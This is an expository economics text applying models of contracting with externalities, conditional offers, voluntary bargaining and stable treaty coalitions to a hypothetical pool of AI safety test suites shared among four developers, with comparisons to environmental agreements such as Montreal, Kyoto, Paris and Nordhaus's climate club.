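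Proposition 6 compares confidential and public offers when the parties are identical and each trades one unit or none, like the four developers. If a party benefits less from others' trades when it trades itself than when it doesn't, the coordinator trades at least as much with confidential offers as with public ones. If a party benefits more when it trades, the coordinator trades no more with confidential offers than with public ones.

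In the overlapping pool, when the number of other contributors rises from one to two, a non-contributor gains 6 and a contributor gains 4. Refusing becomes more attractive, so existing contributors would ask for more if they knew about the newcomer. A coordinator with published offers has to pay those increases, while one with confidential offers adds only the newcomer's payment. In the complementary pool, the same change gives a non-contributor 4 and a contributor 6, so existing contributors would accept less if they knew. The coordinator gets that saving only if offers are published, so it has less reason to expand when they are confidential.

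These results imply that secrecy raises total surplus when additional suites matter less to a developer that contributes, and lowers it when they matter more. This holds as long as total surplus rises steadily up to the efficient amount and falls after it, and the two externalities have the same sign. Segal concludes that where secrecy helps, legal limits on the coordinator's power to commit would raise total surplus. If tests overlap, a law requiring a profit-seeking coordinator to publish its terms could therefore lead it to buy fewer suites.

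The rule also covers harmful agreements. The worthless certificates described earlier hurt developers that lack one and don't affect those that hold one. If the coordinator publishes its terms, it can sell all four certificates by dividing and conquering, whatever the developers expect. It can't do this with private offers. If the developers expect nobody to buy, each must be paid 4 to take a certificate, so the coordinator sells none. But selling all four at 5 each is also an equilibrium, so secrecy can protect the developers but isn't guaranteed to.

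| What the coordinator trades | Published offers | Confidential offers, passive beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping suites | 1 suite, surplus 35 | 2 suites, surplus 54 |
| Unrelated suites worth 4 each | None, surplus 0 | None, surplus 0 |
| Complementary suites | 4 suites, surplus 68 | 4 suites, surplus 68; or none, surplus 0 |
| Worthless certificates | 4 sold, surplus −16 | 4 sold, surplus −16; or none, surplus 0 |

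The comparison is least reliable when the parties differ. Segal points out that Conditions W and D aren't enough for Proposition 6, because the way the parties divide a given total may affect the coordinator's profit even when it doesn't affect total surplus. He also notes in the 1997 draft that for a pure public good, the distinction between the two patterns vanishes as the number of parties grows. Secrecy is an issue for AI developers partly because there are few of them.

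### Which pattern fits safety evaluations

Two companies that each write questions about dangerous biology will probably catch many of the same failures, which makes their test suites substitutes. Developers that worry about the same few dangers and build their tests separately are likely to end up with this overlap, so the original numbers seem the better guide to a pool of existing suites.

Some tests make others more valuable. A suite that detects whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test would let a developer trust its results from every other suite more. To rule out a danger with several independent causes, a developer also needs tests for all of them, which is a mild form of the weakest-link problem. Confidential offers could leave a pool of such tests empty.

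Shared standards are a clearer case of complementarity. If developers agree on a common format for running tests and reporting results, each adopter makes the results more comparable for the others, while a developer that keeps its own format benefits little. Segal's closest application is a product that becomes more useful as more people buy it, such as a video recorder that plays other owners' tapes. If non-adopters neither gain nor lose from others' adoption, published offers are efficient, while confidential offers may lead to too little adoption. A coordinator that wanted both tests and a standard might therefore do well to publish its terms for the standard, even if it kept its offers for the tests confidential.

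The value of an additional suite to a contributor may also rise and then fall as the pool grows, in which case Proposition 6 doesn't apply. Suppose pools of one to four suites are worth 2, 12, 18 and 20 to each developer, because the first two suites are useful mainly together and the later ones mostly repeat them. With published offers, the coordinator buys two suites at 1 each, for a surplus of 38. With confidential offers, it buys either three, for a surplus of 57, or none.

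A coordinator could test which pattern it faces by running several developers' suites on the same models and counting how many failures only one suite catches. Heavy overlap would suggest that the suites are substitutes. The test wouldn't be conclusive, since two suites can catch different failures and still be worth no more together than separately. The coordinator would also need access to the suites before buying them, which some developers may refuse.

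### Other ways to read a surprise offer

All the results for confidential offers so far assume passive beliefs. A developer might instead hold symmetric beliefs, meaning it assumes that everyone else got the same surprise offer it did. In the overlapping pool, a developer that expected the other three to accept such an offer would want 9. The coordinator wouldn't pay that for a suite worth 6 to it, so buying only one suite could remain an equilibrium. In the complementary pool, a developer that got an unexpected offer of 1 would think the others had got it too, and would accept if it expected them to. The empty pool would then no longer be an equilibrium. In Example 2, a firm offered extra supplies would assume its rival had been offered them too and would pay less for them, so the supplier could go back to selling 1/4 to each.

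Symmetric beliefs would thus undo much of the effect of secrecy, but they are hard to defend here because a coordinator that secretly changes one offer doesn't have to change the others to match. In the overlapping pool, the coordinator gains by approaching one more developer while leaving everyone else's terms unchanged.

McAfee and Schwartz also introduced wary beliefs, under which a party that gets a surprise offer assumes the coordinator's other offers are the best ones for the coordinator given that surprise offer. In the four-developer example, wary beliefs give the same result as passive beliefs. The coordinator gains 6 from every suite however many it has, so a secret deal with one developer gives it no reason to change its offers to the others. If its gain from each suite fell as the pool grew, a surprised developer might suspect that the coordinator had dropped another developer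 to make the deal with it. It would then expect a smaller pool of overlapping tests and accept a lower payment.

Rey and Vergé consider wary beliefs more plausible than passive ones in many situations, and stress that with passive beliefs there may be no equilibrium at all. The four-developer example has none if the coordinator has to spend 3 to run the pool, but only once it has signed someone, because no expectation about the pool then turns out to be correct. If the developers expect no agreement, the coordinator can secretly offer each of them 1. All four accept, each thinking it is the only one, and the coordinator makes 17. If they expect two suites, they want 5 each, and the coordinator would lose 1, so it would rather cancel everything.

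The coordinator would not gain by dropping only one of those two contributors, since that would save 5 and lose 6. McAfee and Schwartz call an outcome "pairwise proof" if the coordinator can't gain by changing any single party's contract. Segal's condition is stricter because it also requires that the coordinator can't gain by changing several contracts at once.

Rey and Vergé find that equilibria with wary beliefs exist in many situations and that suppliers still behave opportunistically in these equilibria. The temptation to make side deals therefore doesn't depend on passive beliefs, although the exact quantities may depend on them.

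Segal and Whinston (2003) tried to avoid assuming what each party believes about the others' offers. They let the coordinator offer a party a menu of contracts and later pick one itself. Its choice can depend on what it has agreed with the others, so it can use a well-designed menu to reassure a party that doesn't know what those agreements are. An outcome can't be an equilibrium if the coordinator could profit by switching to such a menu, and this limits the possible outcomes without any special assumption about beliefs. In settings where a suitable competitive equilibrium exists, the outcomes approach those of a competitive market as the number of parties grows.

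Menus wouldn't help in the four-developer example. The coordinator gains 6 from each suite regardless of what else it has bought, so it would always pick the same contract from a given menu, and the developer couldn't infer anything about the other deals from that choice. The prediction of two suites therefore still depends on what a developer believes when it gets an unexpected offer.

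## When an offer lapses unless others accept

In the contracts described so far, a developer that refused its offer could still use whatever the others had agreed to contribute. A coordinator can change this with a conditional offer, which takes effect only if a stated number of developers accept. The condition can make a developer pivotal, meaning its refusal would change what the others contribute.

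### All four or none

Suppose the four developers consider a pact, with no payments, in which each contributes its suite to the open pool only if all four sign. A developer that signs gets 11 if the others sign too. If it refuses, the pact lapses and it gets 0, rather than the 20 it would get if the other three contributed anyway. All four therefore have a reason to sign. If they do, the coordinator gains 24 and total surplus reaches its maximum of 68.

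A developer loses nothing by signing if the pact lapses, so signing is never a mistake. Everyone refusing is still an equilibrium, because no developer can bring the pact into force alone. Segal shows that the coordinator can rule this out by promising to pay those who accept if somebody else refuses. With a promised payment of 1, each developer does better by signing, whatever it expects the others to do. If all four sign, the coordinator pays nothing.

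A lower threshold leaves room for free-riders.

| Signatures required | Developers that sign | Payoff of each signatory | Payoff of each non-signatory | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 54 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 20 | 65 |
| 4 | 4 | 11 | – | 68 |

With a threshold of three, all three signatories are needed, and each would lose 9 by refusing. The fourth developer gets 20 by staying out and 11 by joining, so it free-rides.

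The table assumes that the developers settle who stays out. With a threshold of three, each wants to be the one that stays out and gets 20. If they can't coordinate and each signs with the same probability, the equilibrium probability is three-quarters. The pact then fails about 26% of the time, and the average surplus is only 49. A pact that needs all four signatures avoids this problem because it can't take effect if anyone stays out.

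Some conditions instead raise the price the coordinator must pay. Suppose it invites bids for exactly two suites, so that if one developer declines, another takes its place. No developer can then affect the size of the pool, so each wants the full 11 for its suite. With separate published offers, the coordinator could have bought the same two suites for 5 each.

### Segal's Proposition 10

With separate offers, the coordinator's profit was total surplus minus the reservation payoffs, and both depended on the same list of trades, x. A conditional contract lets the coordinator plan separately for refusals. If yⁱ is the list of trades that the others will make if party i alone refuses, the profit becomes

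f(x) + Σuᵢ(x) − Σuᵢ(0, yⁱ)

The coordinator can now choose x to maximise total surplus and choose each yⁱ to make refusing as unattractive as possible. By Proposition 10, a coordinator who can commit to any such rule will do this, so the outcome is efficient. When non-signatories benefit from others' signing, the harshest response to a refusal is to trade with nobody, which amounts to requiring unanimity.

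The proposition is about the size of the surplus, not who gets it. As in the closed pool, a profit-seeking coordinator could charge each developer 11 and keep the whole surplus of 68. A pact without payments produces the same surplus, but the developers keep 44 of it.

When signing harms non-signatories, the harshest punishment for refusing is to trade as much as possible with everyone else. The seller of worthless safety certificates could ask each developer for 9 in return for issuing none. If one refused, the other three would have to take certificates under their contracts, and the refuser would lose 9. All four would therefore pay, and the seller would collect 36. This is efficient because nobody wastes effort on paperwork, but it is also a protection racket, and each developer loses 9, the same as when the seller sold them certificates.

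### Shareholders who hold out

The unanimity condition has a precedent in research on company takeovers, where shareholders hold on to their shares, as in Segal's example. Grossman and Hart showed in 1980 that this refusal to sell can prevent a bid altogether. Suppose a company's shares are worth 10 each under its present managers and would be worth 14 under a bidder. If the company has thousands of small shareholders, each assumes that their decision won't affect the outcome. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed will sell for no less than 14. At that price the bidder makes nothing on the shares and can't recover the cost of bidding, so it doesn't bid.

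Bagnoli and Lipman (1988), in *Successful Takeovers without Exclusion*, replied that a company has a finite number of shareholders and that a bidder can always make some of them pivotal. One of their solutions is a conditional bid, in which the bidder offers 10 per share provided that every shareholder sells everything. A shareholder who refuses makes the bid fail and keeps shares worth 10 each. Shareholders therefore lose nothing by selling, and the bidder keeps the whole improvement.

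Shareholders can also be pivotal without such a condition if the company's value jumps once the bidder holds enough shares. Suppose each shareholder owns one share and the bidder needs half the shares to gain control. If the bidder offers 10 per share, there is an equilibrium in which exactly half the shareholders sell, because each seller knows that keeping its share would block the takeover. The bidder captures half the improvement, and the shareholders who didn't sell get the rest.

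Segal points out that the bidder can do better if each shareholder owns two shares. The bidder offers only 6 per share, and in equilibrium each shareholder sells one share and keeps the other, which rises to 14. The total of 20 is what the two shares were worth before, so the bidder captures the whole improvement.

A safety pool would have a jump like this if the tests were useless until a minimum number of suites was available. The overlapping pool has no such jump, so its developers are pivotal only if the contract makes them pivotal.

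### If one developer refuses anyway

Proposition 10 assumes that the coordinator can commit to abandoning the deal. Suppose three developers have signed the unanimity pact and the fourth refuses. The pact lapses, but the three can then sign a new one that covers only themselves. Each gets 9 by doing so, compared with 0 if they give up. A developer that expects this will refuse, because it then gets 20 instead of the 11 it would get by signing.

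The other three could make the same calculation, so the new pact might lose members too. Researchers who study treaties call a coalition stable if no member would leave and no outsider would join after making this kind of calculation.

The three do have some reason to hold out. Each would get 11 instead of 9 if the fourth joined, so waiting is worthwhile if they expect the fourth to give in and the delay reduces each one's payoff by less than 2. But the fourth would gain 9 by outlasting them, so it has more reason to hold out.

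The threat is more believable when the suites are worth more together than separately. In the complementary pool described earlier, where one to four suites are worth 2, 6, 12 and 22 to each developer, the three would get only 1 each by going ahead without the fourth, and another 10 each if it joined. The fourth would get 12 if the others went ahead without it and 11 if it joined, so it could gain at most 1 by refusing.

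Signatories could also commit themselves in advance by each leaving a deposit of more than 9 with an outside body, which would keep a developer's deposit if that developer contributed to an incomplete pool. A penalty clause among the three wouldn't be enough, because all three would want to cancel it once the fourth had refused. A government institute might find the outside role awkward, since enforcing the rule would mean punishing companies for sharing safety tests.

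### Missing answers and large groups

An offer can lapse even when everyone believes the threat to withdraw it. A developer might intend to sign but miss the deadline because its board meets late or its lawyers raise a question. If each party fails to respond 5% of the time, a pact that requires every party to sign takes effect 81% of the time with four parties and only 36% of the time with twenty.

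With four developers, this reduces the average surplus from 68 to about 55. A threshold of three still leaves one developer free-riding, but it does about as well if three developers intend to sign, because three answers are more likely to arrive than four.

A pact among twenty parties could allow for missing answers by requiring only 18 signatures. If all twenty intended to sign, it would take effect 92% of the time. But one party's refusal would change the outcome only if exactly two of the other 19 failed to respond, which happens about 18% of the time. The allowance therefore also makes it less risky for a party to refuse on purpose.

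Segal's Proposition 12 shows that no condition can avoid this problem in a large enough group. Each of N parties independently fails to respond with probability ε, and the coordinator can't tell an accident from a refusal. When ε is small, the chance that everyone responds is about e^(−Nε). Segal lets N grow while ε shrinks slowly enough that Nε, the expected number of missing responses, keeps growing. For example, 100 parties that each fail 10% of the time produce 10 missing responses on average, while 10,000 parties that each fail 1% of the time produce 100.

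In the limit, the coordinator does no better than if every party took the total as given. Its plan for incomplete responses now has to both deter refusals and preserve the surplus. Stopping whenever an answer is missing would deter refusals, but it would destroy the surplus almost every time. In the evaluation example, a developer that took the pool as given would want 11 for its suite, and the coordinator wouldn't pay more than 6, so the pool would stay empty.

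The proof also shows how large a group has to be. In Segal's model, the profit that the coordinator can gain by making parties pivotal is at most

β√((1 − ε)/(Nε))

where β is the largest total value, positive or negative, that the parties could get as non-signatories. If ε is 5%, the square root is about 0.97 for 20 parties, so the limit has almost no force. For 2,000 parties it is just under 0.1. If the expected number of missing answers doesn't grow with the group, the result no longer holds, because there is always some chance that everyone responds.

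Proposition 11 gives a similar result without accidents, but only for contracts in which one party's answer barely changes the total, such as separate offers and auctions but not unanimity conditions. The proposition also requires the parties' payoffs to change smoothly with the total. Segal thinks this is realistic for takeovers, since a bidder with 49% of a company could probably make most of the improvements it could make with 51%. On this view, Grossman and Hart were right about large companies.

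Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so these limits matter less for them than whether anyone believes the threat to let the offer lapse. An agreement covering the thousands of businesses that use such models would face both these limits and the problem of making the threat believable.

### Whether to come to the table

Many economists would expect the developers to solve this problem by bargaining. The idea goes back to Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) points out that the Coase theorem is ambiguous, but *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives a clear modern version, in which voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if property rights are well defined and perfectly enforced, the parties have complete information, and negotiation costs nothing.

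The argument is powerful because any inefficient outcome leaves room for a deal that would make everyone better off. Suppose three developers have contributed and the fourth is free-riding with a payoff of 20. It would want a payment of 9 to contribute. Its suite would bring the other three developers 2 each and the coordinator 6, for a total of 12, so they could pay the 9 and still have 3 to share. The same is true of any smaller pool, so parties that stop short of 68 must have missed such a deal. If negotiating takes no time or effort, it is unclear why they would stop there.

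Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that some parties may not take part in the bargaining. If participation is truly voluntary, each party first decides on its own whether to take part, and only those that do can bargain with one another.

Suppose the developers in the evaluation example meet without the coordinator, and those that attend agree on whatever is best for them jointly and split the gains equally. Two developers would get 5 each, and three would get 9 each. Four would get 11.75 each by building three suites and compensating the builders. But a developer can get 20 by staying away if it expects three others to attend, or 16 if it expects two. If it expects only one other to attend, it gets 5 by attending and 0 by staying away.

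It is therefore an equilibrium for exactly two developers to attend, with a total surplus of 54. If the developers can't agree on who attends, and each attends with the same probability, that probability is about 37% in equilibrium, and the pool is empty more than half the time. The bargaining works as Coase's followers would expect, but too few developers attend.

In their simple model of a public good, Dixit and Olson find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. Even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. One reason small costs can matter is that a large group gains little by waiting for its last member. If twenty parties share a cost of 100 equally, each pays 5. If one stays away, the other nineteen pay about 5.26 each. If another meeting would cost each of them more than the extra 0.26, they will go ahead without the absentee, which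 then has no reason to come.

In equilibria of Dixit and Olson's model where attendance is a matter of chance, an efficient outcome also becomes less likely as the group grows, as Healy (2007) notes in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*. People may cooperate more than the model predicts, however. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports an experiment based on the model in which outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly in larger groups.

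Ellingsen and Paltseva take seriously two good replies that Coase's defenders can make to Dixit and Olson. First, the Coase theorem assumes well-defined property rights, so it doesn't apply to a public good from which nobody can exclude outsiders. Second, Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria, so they need to explain why rational parties can't coordinate on one.

To meet both objections, Ellingsen and Paltseva use goods that owners can stop outsiders from using, and find cases with no efficient equilibrium in pure strategies. In their example, two families live on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If the families bargain as equals, they buy the high-quality cable and gain 8 each.

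Suppose one family refuses to discuss the purchase. The other family can buy a cable alone and sell access to it later, splitting the value of that access equally. It would gain 4 from the better cable (24 − 32 + 12) and 5 from the worse one (20 − 25 + 10), so it buys the worse one. The family that refused gets 10, more than the 8 it would have got by cooperating, and the total gain falls from 16 to 15.

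This weakens the case for closing the evaluation pool. Earlier, the threat of exclusion persuaded all four developers to join. But if three have built a pool, they can profit by selling access to the fourth, which values it at 20. An even split of that gain would leave the fourth with 10, slightly less than the 11 it would have got by joining at the start. If it could bargain for more than 55%, it would do better to wait. In Ellingsen and Paltseva's general model, too, the club tends to shrink and the quality of what it builds falls as outsiders gain bargaining power.

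The argument depends on what a party can do while staying away. Following Dixit and Olson, Ellingsen and Paltseva assume that a party can ignore others' offers for as long as it likes, which they think nobody should dispute. They also assume that a party that has committed to staying away can't make an early offer of its own, which they concede is more debatable. If a family could refuse to listen but still propose a deal, it might ask for more than half the gain from the better cable, and both families could prefer that deal to the worse cable.

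The argument also requires contributions to substitute for one another. In the classic example of a beekeeper and an apple grower, the bees and the orchard make each other more productive. Neither party gains by avoiding the other, so Coase's reasoning works well there.

### Paying each other to contribute

Jackson and Wilkie find a different obstacle, which arises even if everyone takes part. In their main example, two players can each contribute one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each nets 2. If only one does, the contributor nets −1 and the other player gets 4. If neither does, both get 0.

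Suppose each player makes a binding promise to pay the other 2.5 for contributing. Each player then does better by contributing, whatever the other does. Both contribute, the payments cancel, and each ends up with 2, as Coase would have expected.

But either player can do better by making different promises. It can promise to pay the other player 10 if it contributes itself, which commits it to not contributing. It can also promise to pay 1.1 if the other player contributes alone. The other player now gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 by not contributing, so it contributes. The player that changed its promises gets 2.9 instead of 2, while their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3.

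Players therefore use side payments to change the game in their own favour, which needn't lead to the best result for the group. Jackson and Wilkie show that side payments can even lead to inefficient outcomes in a game that had an efficient equilibrium without them. Earlier studies of matching contributions, in which one donor promises to match what another gives, found efficient outcomes. Jackson and Wilkie attribute the difference to those studies' limits on what players could promise.

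This suggests that a pact among AI developers should allow only simple promises, such as contributing a suite if the others do. Jackson and Wilkie expect that where free side contracting fails, institutions will develop, including restrictions on side contracts, bonding agents and binding third-party adjudication. They also find that efficient outcomes are easier to reach with three or more players than with two, so their two-player example probably overstates the difficulty for four developers.

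## Environmental treaties and the countries that stay out

A unanimity clause can't make a fourth developer sign if the other three would go ahead without it. Governments that negotiate environmental treaties face a severe form of this problem, because no court can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it. Economists who study these treaties usually assume no coordinator and no binding threat. They look for a stable coalition, a set of signatories that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

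The stable coalition in the four-developer example has two members, assuming that all signatories contribute whenever that leaves them better off than having no agreement. A lone signatory would get −1, so it wouldn't contribute. Two signatories get 5 each. If one left, the other would stop contributing and both would get 0, so neither leaves. A third developer would get 9 by joining and 16 by staying out, so it stays out.

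A group of three is unstable for the same reason, since the other two would carry on if one left. A group of four is also unstable, because a member would gain by leaving even if another then followed. Two of the four developers therefore sign, and total surplus is 54. Two also attended in the version of Dixit and Olson's bargaining described earlier.

Three developers sign in the complementary pool, where the suites are worth more together. If one of them left, the other two would get −5 each by contributing, so they wouldn't contribute. All three are therefore needed, but the fourth developer still does slightly better by staying out. More developers sign than in the overlapping pool, but total surplus is only 33 out of a possible 68.

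### Why at most three countries sign

A developer either contributes its suite or doesn't, but a country can choose how much pollution to cut. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no third party can enforce. *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, works through a version that needs only simple algebra.

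There are N identical countries. Country i cuts its pollution by qᵢ, and the cuts add up to Q. With the simplest choice of units, the country's payoff is

Q − qᵢ²/2

Each unit of pollution cut is worth 1 to every country, and the cost of cutting one more unit rises in proportion to how much the country has already cut. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because cutting more would cost it more than it gains. Without a treaty, N countries therefore cut a total of N units.

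Now suppose k countries sign a treaty and choose the cuts that are best for them jointly. Each unit is worth k to the group, so each member cuts k units, while each outsider still cuts 1. A member's payoff is

k²/2 + N − k

If it left, the remaining k − 1 members would cut only k − 1 units each, and its payoff would be

(k − 1)² + N − (k − 1) − 1/2

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the gain from staying, which simplifies to

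(k − 1)(3 − k)/2

A country's gain from signing is positive in a coalition of two, zero in a coalition of three and negative in any larger one. If indifferent countries sign, the stable coalition has three members. This limit doesn't depend on the total number of countries, so it is the same for ten as for two hundred.

For ten countries, the figures are:

| Signatories | Total cut | Payoff of each signatory | Payoff of each non-signatory | Total surplus |
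|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 500 |

The coalition holds together because the remaining members cut less when one of them leaves. If a country leaves a group of three, the other two each reduce their cuts by 1 unit, and the country that left reduces its own by 2. It loses 4 units of benefit and saves 4 in costs, so it gains nothing by leaving. If it leaves a group of four, it loses 6 and saves 7.5, so it is better off outside. The members' response is credible because it is in their own interest, but it is too weak to keep a large group together.

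Cooperation could add 405 to total surplus, and the three-country treaty achieves 48 of that, or about 12%. For a hundred countries, the share is about 0.1%, according to a formula in Karp and Simon (2012), *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*.

Countries might do slightly better with several treaties. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, points out that ten identical countries could form five pairs, which in this model would cut 20 units in total. Separate pairs wouldn't help the four developers, because once two suites were in the pool, the other two would each drop from 16 to 11 by contributing theirs.

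### Models with larger coalitions

The limit of three depends on the costs and benefits that Barrett assumed. The FAO report lists other versions in which anywhere from none to all of the countries sign, depending on the numbers used. But when there are many countries, a large share of them sign only if full cooperation would add little to what they would do anyway.

In a simple case from Karp and Simon, each of ten countries can cut its pollution by up to 1 unit, at a cost of c per unit, and each unit cut is worth 1 to every country. Signatories cut their pollution only if there are at least c of them, so the stable coalition is the smallest group for which cutting is worthwhile. If c is 2.5, three countries sign and the world gains 22.5 out of a possible 75. If c is 7.5, eight sign and the world gains 20 out of a possible 25. More countries sign when cutting is expensive because it takes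 a larger group to make cutting worthwhile, and the group would stop cutting if any member left.

A less ambitious treaty can also attract more members. Suppose the signatories in Barrett's model count one another's benefits at a fraction a of their full value. If k countries sign, each cuts 1 + a(k − 1) units, and a member gains by staying as long as k − 1 is less than 2/a. If a is 2/9, all ten countries can sign, though the tenth is indifferent between signing and staying out. Each cuts 3 units, so the total is 30 instead of 16, and total surplus is 255 instead of 143.

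Once all ten countries have signed, each would get 50 if they all cut 10 units each, compared with 25.5 if they all cut 3, so they have a reason to raise their targets later. If countries expect this, they have a reason to stay out again. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, also find that limited cooperation can support a large coalition. They describe a choice between broad, shallow, short-lived agreements and narrow, deep, long-lasting ones.

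Karp and Simon showed how coalitions can grow without lowering the treaty's ambition. In Barrett's example, marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more unit, rises in a straight line. Karp and Simon proved that when benefits are linear, no more than two countries sign if marginal cost rises ever more steeply, but a coalition of any size can be stable if marginal cost flattens out. In that case, one new member makes the others cut much more, so leaving does more damage.

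The main example is electricity, illustrated here with invented numbers. Ten countries each emit 1 unit from coal, and each unit cut is worth 1 to every country. Switching to solar power removes a country's emissions at a cost of 3.9. Four countries sign, because if one left, the remaining three wouldn't find solar worthwhile. Then gas becomes available, which removes half a unit at a cost of 0.8. Now a pair that switches to gas is stable, and so is a group of seven that switches to solar. If one of the seven left, the other six would prefer gas to solar, and the total cut would fall from 7 to 3. That member gets 3.1 by staying and would get 3 by leaving.

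The new technology could therefore raise total surplus from 24.4 to 42.7, or lower it to 8.4 if only the pair forms. The larger coalition, a group of seven, would no longer be stable if solar cost 4.2 instead of 3.9.

*Stable International Environmental Agreements: Large Coalitions that Achieve Little* (2019), a reply to Karp and Simon, argues that if each new member must make the others multiply their cuts, the cuts have to be tiny until almost everyone has joined. In one case with a hundred countries, 23 sign, but each cuts only about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁶ of what it would under full cooperation. The exceptions are a treaty that everyone signs and a cost curve that turns steep just where the stable coalition stops. The solar example is the second kind of exception, because a country that has stopped emitting can't cut any further.

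*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) presents a model in which the length of a treaty makes large coalitions possible. The treaty sets countries' emissions but not their investment in green technology. A country with plenty of green technology can expect the next treaty to demand deeper cuts. Countries therefore invest less when new negotiations are close, which economists call a hold-up problem.

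If a country that was expected to sign refuses, the others expect it to return at the next negotiation. They don't want to lock in a weak treaty without it, so they sign a short-term one. This discourages investment, and the extra pollution harms the country that refused. The threat of a short-term treaty is credible because the remaining members would prefer one if a country refused. If the treaty also covered investment, a short term would do little harm, and few countries would join.

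In *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, Harstad concludes that members should settle a treaty's length only after they know who has joined. He also warns that several equilibria exist, so the large coalition forms only if countries expect it. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add that if countries can cheaply build clean technology that is quick to install, the hold-up problem becomes irrelevant and large coalitions are no longer feasible. In a model calibrated to data, Eichner nevertheless finds that a treaty on emissions alone supports a larger coalition than one that specifies everything.

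### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

Real treaties have far more than three members. Harstad reports an average of 25 countries per environmental agreement, and more than three-quarters of agreements have more than five. But we can't tell from membership figures whether countries do anything they wouldn't have done anyway. About 150 countries had signed the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions by the time of the FAO report, which raises the possibility that such agreements only require what countries would have done without cooperating.

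The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the strongest case of a treaty that is both broad and deep. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and the parties have ended almost all production of the chemicals it originally covered. They also agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with non-parties, and in 1990 they created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the phase-out.

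However, rich countries had good reasons to act even without these provisions. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the US government estimated that the health benefits to its own population far exceeded the cost. In Karp and Simon's simple case, every country cuts its pollution without a treaty if c is less than 1, so a treaty has no free-rider problem to solve. High participation among countries in that position is weak evidence about treaty design.

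Poorer countries are a better test, because the change cost them more relative to what they gained. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the fund, which suggests the payments mattered. But the trade restrictions were taking effect and substitutes were improving in the same years, so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

In a wider review of treaties published in 2003, which Nordhaus cites, Barrett found very few agreements on global public goods that made countries invest much more than they would have alone. The successful ones included penalties from outside the treaty's own subject, such as trade restrictions. This is some evidence that treaty design matters, but it isn't conclusive, since governments may be more willing to accept penalties when they expect compliance to be cheap.

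The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was meant to cut greenhouse gases, for which countries had no comparably cheap substitutes. Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*, counts 37 countries that accepted legally binding cuts, averaging 5%. The United States helped design the treaty but never ratified it, and other countries later dropped out. Nordhaus said in a lecture that "there were no penalties for dropping out" (IIASA, *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties*, 2014).

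Nordhaus's simulations started with the countries that had Kyoto targets and let them leave or let others join. Every run ended with no cooperation. He also notes in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, that even permanent Kyoto cuts would have had only a limited effect on climate change. The treaty's cuts were too small to solve the problem, yet they still required more than some members were willing to give.

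The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country write its own plan. Nearly every country has joined, though the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. Nordhaus argues in *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) that Paris shares Kyoto's basic flaw of being voluntary, which invites free-riding. In Barrett's model, a country that chooses its own target picks 1 unit, just as it would without a treaty. The model leaves out public pressure and the effect of seeing other countries' plans, so it may underestimate Paris's effect. But near-universal membership isn't evidence that Paris has overcome free-riding.

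### A club that taxes outsiders' exports

Nordhaus proposed that countries willing to cut emissions form a climate club. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price, a charge for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff lowers the payoff from refusing to join, much as closing the evaluation pool did, but it doesn't require excluding outsiders from the public good itself, which is impossible for a stable climate.

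He simulated the club with a model of 15 regions. In one example, the carbon price is $25, all other high-income countries have joined and the United States is deciding what to do. Its annual gains and losses, in billions of dollars, are:

| Tariff on non-members | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the change comes from $36.7 billion in trade gains the United States would make as a member by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. These gains would disappear if every country joined. But Nordhaus also estimates that the United States would lose $10 billion a year as the only outsider, even with a 2% tariff. This is more than the $8.2 billion it would save by staying out, so it would still join.

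Nordhaus tested four carbon prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%. No region joined without a tariff.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if all join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All the gains from cooperation with a tariff of 3% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All the gains with a tariff of 3% or more |
| $50 | 36% | More than 90% of the gains with a tariff of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Few of the gains except at the highest tariffs, and never full participation |

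A higher carbon price makes membership much more expensive but leaves the trade penalty unchanged. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produces a lower average carbon price than a $50 target because so many regions stay out. The club therefore works best for moderate cuts. Countries that burn a lot of carbon for each unit of output are the least likely to join. South Africa joins in 45% of the cases with a tariff, compared with 88% for Canada.

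The most important objection is that Nordhaus assumes outsiders won't retaliate with tariffs of their own. If they did, members would lose some or all of their trade gains, and a small club facing many outsiders might collapse. He proposes changing international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and ban retaliation, but countries that expect to be punished would have to accept those changes.

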